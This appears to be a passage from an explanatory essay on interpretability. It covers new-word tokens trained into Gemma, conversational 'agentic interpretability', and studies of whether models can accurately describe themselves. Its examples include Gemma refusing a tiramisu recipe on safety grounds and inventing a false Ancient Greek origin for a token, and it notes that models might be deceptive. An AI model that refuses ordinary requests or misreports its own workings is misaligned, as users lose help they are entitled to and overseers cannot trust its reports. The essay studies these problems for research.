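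| Capable systems converge on human concepts | Separately trained programs and people group new cases in the same way, and the programs use those groupings | Programs agree more with one another as they improve, but less with people |

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger models should match brain activity better, as should models trained on more tasks or on both pictures and text. Such a match would support the idea that models' representations are converging with people's, but it would not show that people could put the shared concepts into words.

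Chess allows a more direct test. In Schut and colleagues' study, grandmasters did not improve on five of the concepts that weaker versions of AlphaZero had learned from examples, but the lesson was too short to be good evidence of a permanent limit. Researchers could teach those five concepts again with more examples, computer analysis and several weeks of practice. If strong players still made no progress, the case for a lasting limit would be somewhat stronger, though a different teaching method might work.

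## Can new words or conversation convey a machine's concepts?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only example positions to learn from and couldn't ask questions about them. Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed two other ways to convey a machine's concepts. One adds new words to a language model's vocabulary, and the other has the model explain itself in conversation. Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, co-wrote both proposals.

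### What a good word leaves out

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They therefore see understanding AI as partly a communication problem, and argue that people need a short way to refer to a machine's concept before they can discuss it.

A useful word leaves out most details but keeps enough to be informative. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply again, while a listener learns almost nothing from a word as broad as "thing". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think explanations of networks involve the same tradeoff. A full trace of the computation is too specific to reuse, and a record of inputs and outputs is too coarse to predict what the network will do next. They note that biologists have mapped the entire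 nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to understand it.

Familiar words can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. People who hear that name are likely to expect the unit's activation to match human judgments of sarcasm too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write the concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from the human one. The user who named CIGOL's relation p39 "adjacent" created a similar false impression.

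One objection to new words is that ordinary language can already describe any concept if the description is long enough. Supporters of new words accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily talk about a houseboat. This is a good reason to name a concept once people grasp it, but a name doesn't teach the concept. New names slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments, where participants had no time to get used to them.

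### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The technique adds one token and trains only its embedding:

1. Create a token that appears in no existing text, and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. Write prompts that use it in ordinary sentences, such as "Give me a ~brief answer", where "~brief" is the new token.
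3. Pair each prompt with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to make the first answer more likely, leaving every other number in the model fixed.
5. Use the token in new prompts.

In the simplest version, the training looks for the embedding *e* that minimises the average of

−log p(*y* | *x*, *e*),

where *x* is a prompt and *y* is the answer that shows the concept. A version that also makes the other answer less likely usually works better. The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the new word out.

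Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first used this method to teach human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. When they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, ordinary Gemma never complied on the test questions. It complied much more often when a trained token replaced the word "ensure" in the request.

A second token stood for variety. Its training examples came from a stronger model, which was shown earlier answers to a question and wrote a different one. The researchers then had Gemma guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Ordinary Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that it would find the number only about 20% of the time even after 100 tries, roughly the chance that the hidden number is 5 or 7. With the new token, its guesses varied far more.

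Only their third experiment tried to convey a machine's concept to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a token on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. With the token in place of "good", requests for an "extremely good" answer produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and requests for an "extremely not good" answer produced answers that averaged 3.2. One of the latter was a refusal, on safety grounds, to give a tiramisu recipe. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest.

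A person could learn from this that Gemma marks refusals down. But Gemma strongly tended to give a 4, so an average of 3.8 isn't evidence that the token improved its answers. Most of the difference may come from refusals in the other group.

### Asking a model what its new word means

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model seven new words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked it to describe each word. They trained each word on 2,100 examples of its concept and never gave the model a definition.

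They collected two kinds of description. For the short kind, Gemma listed synonyms. For the long kind, it answered 12 questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. The researchers then ran what they call plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word in the prompt with the description and checking whether Gemma behaved the same way.

In the results, 0% means Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples. For flattery, ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples scored 8.5, so a prompt that produced a score of 5.05 would get 50%.

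| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions mostly worked, and the clear exception was the word for frequent use of "like". But Gemma's replies to the 12 questions could display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often the replies contained "like". To that extent, the description came from Gemini's observation of the replies rather than from Gemma's account of itself.

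A description can also pass this test but mislead a person. The training examples for wrong answers came from a model told to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect. The resulting description specifies a confused or unhelpful tone, often with just a random word or string of characters. It made Gemma's answers score even higher for wrongness than the training examples, but a person reading it would expect gibberish instead of a plausible false answer.

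Some synonyms may reflect the embedding's starting point more than its training. The embedding of the word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and the word's synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single" itself.

The strangest synonym was "lack", which Gemma gave for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so not every odd noun had this effect. Hewitt and colleagues call a word like "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way people wouldn't expect, though a person might also guess that "a lack answer" should leave things out.

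Gemma's explanation of the new word was false. It said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and even supplied a pronunciation.

Another word came closer to a concept that only a machine has. It stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property people can't judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when a prompt used the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider a word successful if it gives people useful control, but people can use this one to get such answers without understanding the concept.

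### Learning through conversation

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should act as a teacher. It would keep track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and use this to choose what to explain next. To do so, it could rely on anything from the earlier conversation to an organised record of the user's knowledge. The user would meanwhile come to understand the model better.

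In their hypothetical chess example, a language-model version of AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answers questions. In Schut and colleagues' study, players received the same kind of material whether they got a concept right or wrong, so a responsive teacher could plausibly have done better.

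Kim and colleagues would measure understanding by prediction. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) indicate whether a concept applies to an input *x* and an output *y*. The learner sees new cases and guesses the value of *f*(*x*, *y*), and the score is how often the guess matches the machine's value. If the concept is "answers this model would rate highly", the researchers can get the ratings from the model. When they can't obtain the machine's value, they would have to use practical results instead, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises.

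They describe the method without testing it. Later studies have examined the narrower question of whether a model's written explanation of one answer helps someone predict its other answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) sets up a test in which both people and language models predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations helped a separate model predict answers to related questions, and this held for every model evaluated. Neither design includes a teacher that adapts to a person over a long conversation.

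The approach is also incomplete, because users may never learn about behaviours that don't come up in conversation. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting a network's internals directly for high-stakes uses, especially if the model might be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two methods by changing a model's activations during a conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the results.

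Conversations are also hard to compare. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the user's questions become part of the method, so two people may reach different interpretations of the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary, which others could check, but it would still reflect the questions that one person asked.

### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

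The main objection to both proposals is that a model's account of itself can be fluent but wrong, like Gemma's Greek etymology. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and compare them to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't state the rules of grammar.

Researchers test whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that they can use but an observer of their behaviour can't. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own behaviour. Training improved their judgements considerably, even on new kinds of prompts. But when each model was trained on the same data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other did. The models had learned from the data and showed no sign of privileged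 access.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a similar negative result. Models guessed their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, no better than they guessed other models'.

Other results suggest that models have privileged access to their own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that self-explanations contain information an outside observer lacks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that, after a little extra training, models can describe which inputs activate their internal features, and do so better than other models trained for the same task. The more an explaining model resembled its target, the better its explanations were.

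*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the result about features. A model already represents information in its own format, while a different model must first learn to translate it. That would explain the advantage without the model having any special ability to examine itself. The advantage is useful for labeling unnamed features either way, but it gives no reason to trust an untrained model's account of why it chose an answer.

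### Which representations a model can put into words

A study of Anthropic's Claude models gives more direct evidence about what a model can report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. If *h* is the activations in one layer and *h*_final those in the last layer, they calculated

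*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

over 1,000 texts. This measures how a small change in *h* typically affects the last layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for a word is *u* · (*J h*), where *u* is the list of weights the model uses to score that word. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say the word from the needs of one particular sentence.

They then split the vector for each whole concept into a part built from up to 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6–7% of a typical vector's variation. To see which part mattered for reporting, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. At every token in the text, they swapped in one part of another concept's vector, such as rugby's in place of soccer's.

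The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the part built from word directions, but in only 5% with the remainder adjusted to the same strength. This small effect disappeared when the researchers kept the remainder from influencing the word directions in later layers.

This doesn't mean that 93% of what the model knows is beyond words, because variation isn't a measure of knowledge and many features outside the reportable part handle routine matters such as syntax. But a model can use one representation to act on information and another to report it. In one experiment, Claude continued a text with line breaks at about the right width, and no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and Claude answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with ones in the sixties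 changed its answer to 65, but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks.

Asking a question can therefore make hidden information reportable, which is encouraging for teaching by conversation. The experiment also shows that a model's report can change while the behaviour it seems to describe stays the same.

The method is particularly weak at detecting machine-unique concepts because it can detect only concepts named by a single token. Even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the words the method produced. A concept with no name might be scattered across many words or not appear at all. The new words in the Gemma experiments wouldn't help as they stand, since Gemma could read but not produce them. Researchers could train a word that the model can both read and produce, then see whether the model uses it correctly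 without prompting.

### Can the listener predict new cases?

If an explanation lets people predict how a model will classify new cases, they have learned something about the model's concept, regardless of where the explanation came from or whether the model can introspect. A fluent explanation that doesn't help them predict is of little use. For example, someone who could predict how KataGo would evaluate every ring of stones would understand its concept of a living group, even though that concept is wrong about rings.

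Gemma tends to score answers 4 out of 5, so a person who always predicted 4 could look well informed. Researchers should therefore compare participants' accuracy with that of the best constant guess, and with that of people who saw the same examples without the explanation. Someone other than the model should choose the test cases, because the model may pick only cases that fit its explanation.

The listeners should also be people. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as cheap stand-ins during development, but Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did, and a person might not have known how to respond to the word. In Ai and colleagues' 2025 trial, language models likewise gave their highest ratings to explanations that did not help people learn.
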